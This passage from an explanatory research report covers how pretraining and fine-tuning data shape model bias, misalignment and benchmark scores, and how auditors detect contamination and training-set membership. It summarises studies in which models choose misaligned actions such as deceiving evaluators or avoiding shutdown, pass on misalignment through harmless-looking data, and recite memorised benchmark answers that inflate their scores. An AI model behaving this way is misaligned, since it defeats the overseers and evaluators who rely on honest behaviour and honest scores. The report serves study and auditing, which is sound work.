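After fine-tuning, versions of the model trained on left-leaning and right-leaning text had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. On hate speech aimed at Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech aimed at white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored slightly higher, at 86.9 to 86.2. Left-leaning versions flagged misinformation from right-leaning outlets more often and misinformation from outlets such as CNN less often, and right-leaning versions did the reverse.

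These gaps are small, and the pattern has exceptions. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at spotting hate speech against dominant groups such as men, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text was the worst of the four at this. The partisan text also came immediately before fine-tuning, which probably gave it more influence than it would have had scattered through a large corpus.

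Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used the same base model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's representations of words, applied an algorithm meant to remove bias from those representations, or replaced all the weights with random numbers, which left a model with no pretraining.

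None of this made much difference to the occupation task. After the bias-removal step, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The model with no pretraining had biases across occupations that closely matched those of the ordinary model (a correlation of 0.93), so it must have learned them from the biographies. Pretraining mattered somewhat more for toxic comments, where the correlation was 0.64. Skipping it modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the tendency to flag harmless comments as toxic when they contained the word "gay".

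A regression analysis also linked the fine-tuned model's bias more strongly to the fine-tuning data than to bias in the pretrained model. When the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was 10% higher, the model's relative success at recognising women in that occupation was 6.5% higher. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the algorithm did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in relative success.

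Steed and colleagues did find one lasting effect of pretraining. Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in the fine-tuning data barely changed the pretrained model's biases. Simple changes to the fine-tuning data sometimes reduced bias, but only in models that had not been pretrained. A company might therefore clean up its own data and see little benefit.

Feng and colleagues changed the text a model learned from, while Steed and colleagues changed the model itself by correcting its word representations, which may leave much of what it learned about men and women in place. The occupation task also used over 400,000 biographies with a strong stereotype of their own, enough to replace any bias the model had from pretraining. Fine-tuning data that never touch on a subject would not replace the model's existing biases about it.

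Corrections can also survive later training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that some of the reduction in bias from one round of fine-tuning remained after the model was fine-tuned for a new task without any further attempt to control bias.

All these experiments used small models that sort text into categories. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied larger models that generate text and, unlike many earlier researchers, used the same measure of bias throughout. For each of 40 occupations, they recorded how much more often a model chose that occupation when the sentence contained a male pronoun. For the Mistral and Falcon models, the correlation between the biases before and after instruction tuning was above 0.98.

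The biases were somewhat smaller after instruction tuning, but the high correlation does not reflect this because correlation ignores size. It would still be 1 if tuning had halved every bias. Sivakumar and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data and make no claim about causes.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the cheaper design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They asked each question with and without the misleading element and scored the difference between the answers from −1 to 1.

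Researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets. They repeated each combination three times because chance affects fine-tuning results. They then measured 32 biases in every model and tested whether the models' bias profiles grouped better by base model or by instruction dataset. On a standard measure of grouping, where 1 means tight and well-separated groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups.

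The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, although the grouping was loose (0.104) and models with the same base still differed a good deal. The same pattern appeared among Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On one version of a test for it, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while their developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models positive. The base models therefore differed before fine-tuning, in a way that an auditor testing them directly would have missed.

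OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining data may not be the cause. The researchers fine-tuned both with a method that trains a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the base model than ordinary fine-tuning does. This second problem doesn't affect the Llama 2 and Mistral comparison, because their fine-tuners updated all the weights.

### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

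*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the more expensive design. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens but with different text about AI. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which cut 9.3% of the web documents. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. Each model cost roughly $35,000, which is cheap for pretraining.

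All the models then had the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action in the 2,671 scenarios that the invented documents also covered.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, when told it is an AI assistant | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
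|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The first two rows come closest to testing ordinary inheritance, because they differ only in text that people had already put on the web. That text raised the misaligned rate by 13.8 percentage points before post-training. Some of the effect survived post-training, but how much depended on the prompt. The gap was 9.6 points when the prompt told the models they were AI assistants, which is the closest match to the earlier test. It was 5.8 points with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, and 4.1 with neither prompt.

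However, the blocklist removed technical articles about machine learning along with stories about evil robots, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents. The filtered model may have answered differently partly because its training data contained less technical information about AI.

A model trained on added text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining at first chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model, but less often after both had been post-trained. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier for post-training to correct, much as Li and colleagues proposed for models trained on 4chan posts. When the text was added only in midtraining, the model still chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model after post-training. Nobody has a firm explanation for the difference.

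The good behaviour persisted the most through post-training. It also extended to 1,503 scenarios that none of the invented documents covered, where the misalignment rate was 5.9% before post-training and 9.6% after it. One likely reason it persisted is that post-training did little to replace what the models had learned about deception and the pursuit of power, because the safety examples dealt with dangerous requests and toxic language and included little about those subjects.

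The same models also differed on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism before post-training, but post-training removed most of these differences.

The results come from one training run per condition. The questions had two fixed answers, so the results show which answer a small model picks and may not predict what an agent would do. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily.

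### A disposition that depends on later training

Minder and colleagues inserted short comments based on a written set of values into pretraining documents, and found that some of the benefit depended on the post-training that followed. Their usual post-training used 300,000 conversations whose answers a language model had rewritten in the style of those comments. For comparison, they also post-trained models on the same questions with the original answers.

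The models were tested on moral dilemmas that neither stage of training had covered. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug.

After both models trained on the rewritten answers, the 3-billion-parameter model that had seen comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model that had seen none. The rewritten answers alone therefore do not explain the difference, which did not appear with the original answers. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining did not help with the dilemmas either.

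Other benefits depended much less on the match. The model still followed the written values better in a direct test, even when the post-training answers were in a different style. The researchers then removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model that had seen comments in pretraining still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did.

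Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60% made the models better at refusing harmful requests, with most of the gain coming from the first 5%, but hardly changed their choices in the dilemmas. Pretraining seems to have had more influence on those choices, and post-training on refusals.

Because these effects depend on later training, a supplier might test its own post-trained model and find nothing, while a customer's fine-tuning data could happen to match something in the corpus and bring it out. Small experiments could also miss such effects. In one with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 2 points.

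### Traits inside the model

A model can stop showing a trait and still have the internal machinery for it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for that machinery in 17 saved versions of Olmo 3's smaller model from different points in pretraining. They prompted each version to continue a story about a character with a given trait, such as being evil, and then one about a character with the opposite trait. A "persona vector" is the difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases:

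v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

To check that the vector really corresponds to the trait, the researchers added it to the model's activity while it wrote:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activity at one layer, μ is its typical size, and c is the strength of the push. If the text becomes more evil, the vector represents something about evil. The researchers also studied flattery, rudeness and humour.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, except for humour, which had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a directional similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 is identical, but they still worked on the finished model after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

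Post-training made the vectors less effective. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the rudeness vector, which fits the polite style of the example answers. Preference tuning then weakened the evil and flattery vectors, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

The internal directions persisted, but a user who asks an ordinary question may never see the behaviour, since the researchers had to push the model to produce it. The study did not vary the corpus, but its results were similar for Apertus, which was trained on a different mix of data. These traits therefore probably come from human writing in general rather than a flaw in one dataset, and a different corpus would be unlikely to remove them.

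### Drifting back, or fading away

Harmless fine-tuning can also bring back behaviour that post-training suppressed. Ji and colleagues found that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour in this way, and Tice and colleagues say Ji's results suggest that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues tested their own models for the drift and found none. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on 1.86 million conversations, a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models still chose misaligned actions about as often as they had at the end of post-training, regardless of their pretraining data.

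This does not refute Ji and colleagues. Post-training had lowered the rate of the model trained on ordinary web text only from 44.7% to 41.0% with the closest matching prompt, so the model could not drift back far. The models had also seen the multiple-choice questions before, so the new training may have changed them less than unfamiliar material would have. Drift may also depend on the behaviour, since training on harmless data did weaken refusals in the models trained by Maini and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues.

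Other effects fade during later fine-tuning on harmless data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 invented documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

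The amount of text may explain why this effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents. Tice and colleagues used about 500 million even when they added text about well-behaved AI only at the end of pretraining, and the effect still lasted through about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. The comparison between documents and question-and-answer pairs was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens on the subject.

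### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for the fourth premise of the argument about withheld data, that an outsider with the corpus could find the problem. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount this experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* and note that misalignment passed between models in the same way through numbers, code or written reasoning, even after any sign of the trait had been filtered out.

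Anyone who searched the training data would have found only lists of numbers. The trait seems to be transmitted through the choice of certain tokens, and Askin and colleagues cite evidence that it depends on a small set of positions where models with different traits would choose different tokens. A reader could not notice this from a single document.

Askin and colleagues made a "teacher" model misaligned by training it on bad examples of one kind, such as harmful medical advice. They then trained a "student" that started from the same model as the teacher. In one version, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given each token. The misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's own answers. Using other prompts, such as mathematics problems, changed how much misalignment passed,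 but the teacher determined where it showed most.

This matters for pretraining because many developers, including OpenAI, now train on text written by other models. But the experiments involved fine-tuning, and the student in the newer study started from the same weights as the teacher. A model in pretraining starts from random weights and learns from many sources, so the effect could be much weaker.

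The trait was also easy to remove. Further training on aligned examples restored good behaviour, almost regardless of the examples' subject or the kind of task. A developer who found such a problem in testing could therefore correct it without tracing it to the data.

### Which effects lasted

| Effect of earlier training | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political slant in detecting hate speech (Feng and colleagues) | The same labelled examples for every version | Persisted, with differences of a few points at most for most groups |
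| Gender bias in recognising occupations (Steed and colleagues) | Over 400,000 biographies with their own stereotypes | Mostly replaced by the bias in the biographies |
| Pattern of 32 cognitive biases (Itzhak and colleagues) | Either of two instruction datasets | Persisted loosely, and followed the base model more than the dataset |
| Misaligned choices linked to ordinary web text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning | Partly persisted, with a gap of 13.8 points falling to between 4.1 and 9.6 |
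| Misaligned choices from invented text throughout pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | The same | Reversed |
| Aligned choices from invented text throughout pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | The same, then multiple-choice questions and Python | Persisted |
| Differences in narcissism and similar traits (Tice and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning | Mostly faded |
| Safer choices in moral dilemmas (Minder and colleagues) | Conversations with rewritten or original answers | Appeared only with the rewritten answers |
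| Internal directions for traits such as evil (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Persisted, but with less effect on the text |
| Compassion towards animals (Brazilek and Tidmarsh) | 5,000 unrelated instruction examples | Faded |
| Misalignment learned from a teacher model (Askin and colleagues) | Aligned examples on almost any subject | Faded |

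## Test questions in the training data

The payments company probably compared coding models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A model may score highly because it can program, or because the problems were in its training data and it memorised the answers. Only someone with access to that data can check directly whether it contains the problems.

In 2023, OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the newer ones (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*). Ten problems is a small sample, but the sharp difference between older and newer problems suggests that GPT-4 had been trained on the older ones.

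### Copies, paraphrases and discussions

Train-test overlap is the extent to which a model's test data also appear in its training data. Many researchers call it contamination, although *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition. Benchmark makers often post their questions on public websites, where crawlers collect them. Some write questions from text that is already in most corpora, such as Wikipedia. A developer may also store the questions that testers send to its model and train a later model on them.

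Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 14 of them before noon. How many are left?" A corpus could overlap with this question in several ways.

| Kind of overlap | What the corpus might contain |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The question as published, perhaps with its answer |
| Paraphrase | "A florist who cut 24 roses had sold 14 by midday. How many remained?" |
| Discussion of the answer | A teacher's blog post explaining why the baker has 10 rolls left |

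If the training data contains an exact copy of a test question and its answer, a model can recite the answer. It can also learn the method from a paraphrase, and a discussion may supply the answer or the method without repeating the question.

### Searching the corpus

Developers usually look for overlap by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of w words contains w − n + 1 of them, so:

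overlap = (n-grams of the question that occur in the corpus) / (w − n + 1)

The baker question's opening sentence has 12 words, so it contains five 8-grams. If the corpus contains "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 14 of them by midday", the first ten words match. Three of the five 8-grams lie within those ten words, so the overlap is 60%. With 11-grams, the overlap is zero. The florist's version shares no 8-gram with the original.

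Matching on short n-grams also produces false positives. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found that some matches between the Pile and benchmark questions were only stock phrases, such as the definition of a prime number.

Missed paraphrases are the larger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training examples from which a model could learn enough to solve a test problem, even if the wording and story differ. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each problem and a language model to judge whether those passages were duplicates. They then tried several developers' decontamination methods, which are meant to remove test material from training data, on the duplicates.

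| Method | Duplicates of CodeForces problems removed | Duplicates of MBPP problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching 50-character passages | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: matching 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

At least one duplicate turned up for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it seems because a broad definition of overlap can count ordinary learning as contamination. One exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list. Almost any large collection of Python code will include a function that does this, and a model that learns from such code is learning to program.

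Exact copies of test questions can also remain in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported results on that benchmark and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the error because the team had released the data.

### Canary strings

Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and a model that can produce it has probably trained on the files.

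Canary strings fail when someone reposts the questions without them, and they don't cover the original sources of the questions. Anyone can also delete the strings before training. A model that produces a canary string may have learned it from a page that mentions the string but contains no questions.

### Twin benchmarks

Testers can also write a new benchmark that closely matches an old one. If a model does much worse on the new questions, familiarity with the old ones probably raised its old score.

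In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made such a twin for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and named it GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Others solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the answers differed. After a final quality check, the team chose 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

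People could barely tell the two sets apart. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, just above the 20% expected from guessing. They solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models with a large drop could still solve many of the new problems. Microsoft's small Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but answered over half of them correctly.

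*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that compared agents on 89 familiar coding tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The comparison had no check on difficulty like the one for GSM1k, so some of the modified tasks may have been harder.

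Twins take a lot of work to write and stop being useful once they are on the web. They can also miss overlap completely. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and to 87.3% on the other half. A twin in the same style would therefore have shown almost no gap.

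### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) presents a test that needs neither the training corpus nor the model's weights. The test is a kind of membership inference applied to a whole benchmark at once.

The order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, a property called exchangeability. A model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to favour the published order over any other. A model trained on the published file may favour it, because it has learned to predict each question from the ones before. The test has five steps:

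1. Divide the benchmark into r blocks of neighbouring questions.
2. For each block Sᵢ, add up the log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in the published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times, and average the same total over the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published total: sᵢ = log p(Sᵢ) − mean[log p(shuffled Sᵢ)].
5. Check whether the differences are above zero on average, using t = s̄ / (σ / √r).

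Here s̄ is the mean of the differences and σ is their standard deviation. With 50 blocks, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is about 2.8. Chance alone would produce a value that high about three times in a thousand.

The tester needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, so a service that returns only finished answers is not enough.

To see how well the test works, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, it became reliable at about four copies. It cannot detect paraphrases, and it would probably miss a copy with the questions in a different order.

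It can also give false alarms if a benchmark's order is not arbitrary, for example because related questions are grouped together. The researchers suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had this problem.

Oren and colleagues found little sign of copying in four widely used open models, including Llama 2. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied their test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model it tried except the base version of Google's Gemma. It flagged Gemma's instruction-tuned version, which suggests that the overlap entered during post-training. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) compared base and tuned models for this reason.

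### Models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence. They gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | GSM8K problems recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with no credit for recited items |
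|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. After answering one of them, ERNIE generated the next four in their published order, including the misspelling "examble". ERNIE had the highest average of the four models before the adjustment and the lowest afterwards.

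The adjustment is harsh, because it assumes that a model would have failed every problem it can recite. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66, although a capable model could solve many of those problems without having seen them. A model may also have memorised answers that it does not recite, so a low recitation rate does not show that the corpus was clean.

A model that has memorised answers also tends to fail when the questions change. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes small models pretrained on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Some scored close to 100% on the original problems. The researchers also tested models trained on up to 316 copies with reworded problems or changed numbers, and all of them scored close to zero. Making the models choose their words more randomly cut the scores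 of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for the others. These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability beyond memorisation, so a larger model's score would probably fall less.

### Who reports overlap

Developers could publish their test scores with figures for how much of each test appears in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found enough information about this overlap for nine. Four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis or described how they removed test questions. Three of the nine provided new information only after the researchers contacted them.

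Later counts are lower. Wan and colleagues found that none of 13 companies disclosed overlap adequately in 2025, and Ul Islam and Zaman found that none of 41 releases did in 2026. But these counts used a stricter standard, so they do not show that reporting has got worse. Even published overlap figures are hard to compare, because developers choose different n-gram lengths and thresholds for counting a match.

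### How much scores rise

Qin and colleagues estimated the effect of overlap in existing models. Other researchers deliberately add test questions to the training data and compare the resulting models with clean ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model on data that included three copies of six benchmarks. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), Kocyigit and Yildirim put benchmark copies in the pretraining data instead, then fine-tuned the models on clean data.

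| Source | Where the test material was | Estimated rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | In the training data of existing base models | 1.3 to 16.6 points, averaged over 20 benchmarks |
| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection* | In the fine-tuning data, as exact copies | 10.8 points, averaged over six benchmarks |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | In the fine-tuning data, as paraphrases of other questions from the same benchmark | 10 to 11 points |
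| Kocyigit and Yildirim | In pretraining data, followed by clean text and clean fine-tuning | Mostly 2 to 4 points |

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic amount of overlap, with four paraphrases of each question per 10,000 training examples. But they paraphrased 125 questions at once, so paraphrases made up 5% of the data, and they trained the models on that data for ten epochs. For Olmo 3, part of the gap appeared because the clean model's score fell during training. Their estimate may therefore be too high for accidental overlap.

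Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment is the closest to the payments company's situation. They continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but their advantage was close to zero by the end of training.

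The contaminated models' advantage returned when the researchers fine-tuned both the contaminated and uncontaminated models on the benchmarks' separate training questions, which contained no test material. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the benchmarks they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on similar, unseen tests, so some of that gain may reflect real learning.

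The paper's formula gives a margin of error of up to 3.8 points for one comparison on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, which is about as large as the gaps. The argument therefore depends on a gap appearing in nearly every model and on both benchmarks.

### Whether large models forget the questions

Developers have reached different conclusions about how much contamination affected their own models' scores. OpenAI wrote that it had very little effect on GPT-4's results, while Meta estimated that it might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on one common-sense test and 14 on another. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which cites both, argues that a small amount of overlap often has no effect on models trained on very large corpora.

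One study trained a model with 124 million parameters on benchmark questions, some of them repeated 144 times, and then continued training it on clean text. After about 100 tokens of clean text per parameter, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. Modern models often train on much more text per parameter. Olmo 3's smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter.

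The researchers also inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through the training of the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

One cause is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The direct contribution of an early update to the final weights is multiplied by:

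w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

Here γ is the size of each training step, λ is the strength of the decay, and T is the number of later steps. If γλ is 0.00003 throughout, about 5% of the contribution remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3's largest model had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

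Schaeffer and colleagues provide some support for this view. In their small models, ten or fewer copies of MATH hardly raised the score, although even one copy made the models much better at predicting the reference solutions. The similar scores of leading models on GSM8K and GSM1k also fit this view, but those models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve both sets.

However, forgetting depends on when and how often the questions appear in training. Bordt and colleagues found that models retained questions best when they were spread evenly through training, which is likely for a popular benchmark copied across the web. Some of the effect also remained when later training repeated the same text instead of using new text. A model would have little time to forget test questions in midtraining data, because that data comes late.

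Larger models also remember more from the same amount of text. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens with four copies of the test questions, the advantage was 5 points for the model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion. They did not fine-tune their models, so they could not have seen a hidden advantage return, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did.

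A few accidental copies of test questions early in a long training run probably matter little. But ERNIE recited almost all of HumanEval, which shows that we can't assume current models forget such copies. Baidu could search its corpus to find how many copies ERNIE was trained on and at what stage, but neither can be determined from the recited text alone.

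## Auditing a model with and without its corpus

ERNIE's recitations are unusually clear evidence of what was in a training corpus. Most training text leaves weaker evidence, and auditors, meaning anyone other than the developer who examines a model for problems, are limited by their access to the model. Customers of a paid service often see only finished answers. The payments company downloaded its model, so it can also see the probability the model assigns to any text.

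Auditing a model without its corpus tests the third premise of the argument about withheld data, that tests of a finished model do not reliably reveal inherited problems. Comparing the results with what auditors find when they also have the corpus tests the fourth premise, that an outsider with the data could find those problems.

### Guessing whether a text was in the corpus

Membership inference means estimating from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the loss score, the model's average next-token loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on the text it uses, so a low score suggests that the text was in the training data. But the loss is also low on predictable text, such as a standard software licence.

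Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that the model finds hardest. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score is:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. The researchers found that 20% worked best. Suppose a model gives eight of the ten tokens in a line of code a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.01 and 0.05. The loss is 0.84 and the Min-20% score is −3.8. If training on the line had raised the two low probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.30 and the Min-20% score −1.06. The higher the Min-K% score, the more likely the text was in the corpus.

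Researchers usually judge such methods by their AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average of 0.72 for Min-K%. But their training texts were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and their unseen texts were pages about events from 2023 onwards, so a method could score well by distinguishing older text from newer text.

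In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues removed this clue by taking both groups of text from the Pile, whose creators had set some documents aside for testing. They tried five methods on the Pythia language models. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, and the share of seven-word sequences in the unseen text that also occur in the training data.

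| Source of the text | AUC of the loss score | AUC of Min-K% | Seven-word runs shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 32.5% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.527 | 0.530 | 39.3% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.506 | 0.512 | 41.0% |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.683 | 76.9% |

Outside GitHub, no method exceeded 0.6 on any model. One reason is that each text is a tiny part of a huge corpus, and the model usually trains on it about once. Success fell as training used more text, and in other models it rose with each extra pass over the same data. Overlap between unseen texts and the corpus also makes seen and unseen texts harder to distinguish, since a model may have trained on most of an "unseen" document in pieces. The methods did better on unseen texts that shared less with the corpus. But overlap can't fully explain the results, because GitHub had the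 most overlap and the methods did best there.

The GitHub figures are encouraging for the payments company, but at an AUC of 0.68 the wrong file still ranks first about a third of the time. Small edits also cause errors. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text, the methods classified it as unseen, often more confidently than text that really was unseen.

These methods take little compute, so a stronger one might work much better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known methods in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The auditor trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them have seen any given text. The auditor then checks whether the target model's loss on the text is closer to the losses of the models that saw it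 or of those that didn't.

The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack and one pass over a typical amount of data, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. In a separate test, training a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An outsider could not use this method on a closed model, because it requires similar training data and the money to train dozens of models.

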